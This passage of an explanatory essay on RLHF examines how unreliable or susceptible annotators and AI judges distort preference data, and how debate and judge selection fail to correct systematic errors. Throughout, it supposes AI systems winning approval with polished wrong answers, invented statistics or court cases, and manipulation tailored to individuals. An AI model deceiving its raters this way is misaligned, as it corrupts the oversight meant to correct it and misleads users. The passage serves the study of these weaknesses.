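When answer 1 leads by two points, an annotator with a reliability of 1 prefers it 88% of the time, one with 0.5 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with 0 picks at random. An annotator with a reliability of −1 prefers the worse answer 88% of the time.

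Shejole and colleagues estimate the scores and the reliabilities together, without known answers, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for simple verdicts. In their experiments, the method outperformed several alternatives and worked well even when many annotators clicked at random. But like a ranking of judges by agreement, it can't establish from the votes alone whether most annotators are right, because reversing the sign of every score and reliability leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

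*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model also gives each annotator a single reliability for all circumstances. Someone who judges ordinary answers well but always falls for polished wrong ones would get a high overall reliability, so their votes for the polished wrong answers would count heavily.

Huang and colleagues tested whether reliability estimates improve the trained system. They used two data sets, one of which had 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. Those annotators' reliability, measured as agreement with an inferred consensus, averaged 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few answers, so those scores may reflect bad luck.

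The researchers then gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed, and dropped those that looked like ties. Across two models, three training methods and both data sets, scores were higher than with ordinary training in 32 of 36 cases, 15 times by a statistically significant amount. Many of the gains were small. One model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The benchmarks measure which answers win comparisons, so a model could score well by being persuasive even if its answers were false.

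Correcting for leniency helps even less with wrong answers. Raj fitted a separate rating scale for each of 1,394 people and shrank each one towards the average. The error in predicting their ratings fell by 8.58%, but the accuracy in predicting which of two answers they preferred stayed at 68.3%. The correction stretches or shifts a person's whole scale, so it doesn't change which answer scores higher. In the approval example, it would make the ratings of strict and lenient judges comparable without making susceptible judges harder to fool.

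Keeping annotators' identities also creates a risk if the AI system can use them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that a system that learns individual preferences could tailor manipulation to each person. A developer can avoid much of this danger by using identities only to correct the reward model's scores and hiding them from the AI system.

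### Choosing whom to ask

Freedman and colleagues let the learning system choose which judge to ask. In their main simulation, a program recommends conferences to a student and can consult three professors, whose judgement ranges from random to nearly perfect. At each step, the program either makes a recommendation or asks a professor to compare two types of paper. It learned the student's interests more accurately, and made better recommendations, when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random.

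A less skilled professor was sometimes more useful to ask than the best one. Suppose the program knows that one paper is better than another but not whether the lead is one point or three. A near-perfect professor will choose the better paper almost every time either way. A professor with a reliability of 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time if the lead is one point and 82% if it is three, so the program can estimate the lead from how often this professor makes mistakes.

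This works because the simulated professors share the same values and make fewer mistakes when the difference between the answers is larger. Any judge with positive reliability picks the better answer more than half of the time. Freedman and colleagues' tests did not include judges who fall for polished wrong answers, and who therefore pick the worse answer more than half of the time in those cases.

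### Errors that more answers don't remove

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly removes random errors but not systematic ones, a distinction Irving drew in his 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). To get around a systematic error, a debate has to ask the judge different questions.

Condorcet's theorem has the same limit, since adding judges makes a majority less accurate when each judge is usually wrong. The limit also applies to a developer who collects more preference labels. If half the annotators are susceptible, more labels only make it more certain that the polished wrong answer has the higher approval.

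Irving suggests a way to make debate more robust to systematic errors. Suppose people give wrong answers to at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One AI debater, Alice, defends a statement, and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the human's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that same share. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such set of answers.

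The proposal has two serious problems. A person may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer the discussion so that most of their questions fall within that 1%. A reader of the post also objected that the answers relevant to any one statement may be such a tiny share of all answers that Bob could replace all the relevant ones. Irving presents the idea as theory and has not tested it on people.

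### Do similar judges share more errors?

Selecting skilled judges should reduce both kinds of error if their skill comes from checking facts and sources. But selection can also make judges more alike, and researchers do not appear to have tested whether this makes human judges more likely to share errors.

Selecting judges by their test scores could give an AI a new incentive to deceive, even when every selected judge has an excellent record. Suppose a third of annotators fall for invented statistics, another third for invented court cases and the rest for faulty code. Each trick wins about 52% approval on average, less than the 60% for honest answers. The developer then tests everyone on court cases and code, and keeps those who make no mistakes. The remaining annotators all fall for invented statistics, which now win 95% approval.

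The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had similar backgrounds and had passed the same skill checks, and most of them got worse together. This fits the idea that they shared weaknesses, but the study had no more varied group for comparison.

Research on AI judges suggests another reason why a good record may not last. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) studied AI models that judge whether other AI systems have fixed software faults, and compared their verdicts with test results. The judges were more likely to accept failed fixes from stronger systems, even when Li accounted for which tasks the systems had failed. In a follow-up with eight versions of another coding system, the correlation between a version's capability and the share of its failed fixes that judges accepted averaged 0.94.

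When Li used a judge's error rates on an older version to correct verdicts on a newer one, the error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li did not measure whether people also accept more failures from stronger systems. If they do, the share of errors a reviewer catches in one AI model will overstate the share they catch in a stronger successor.
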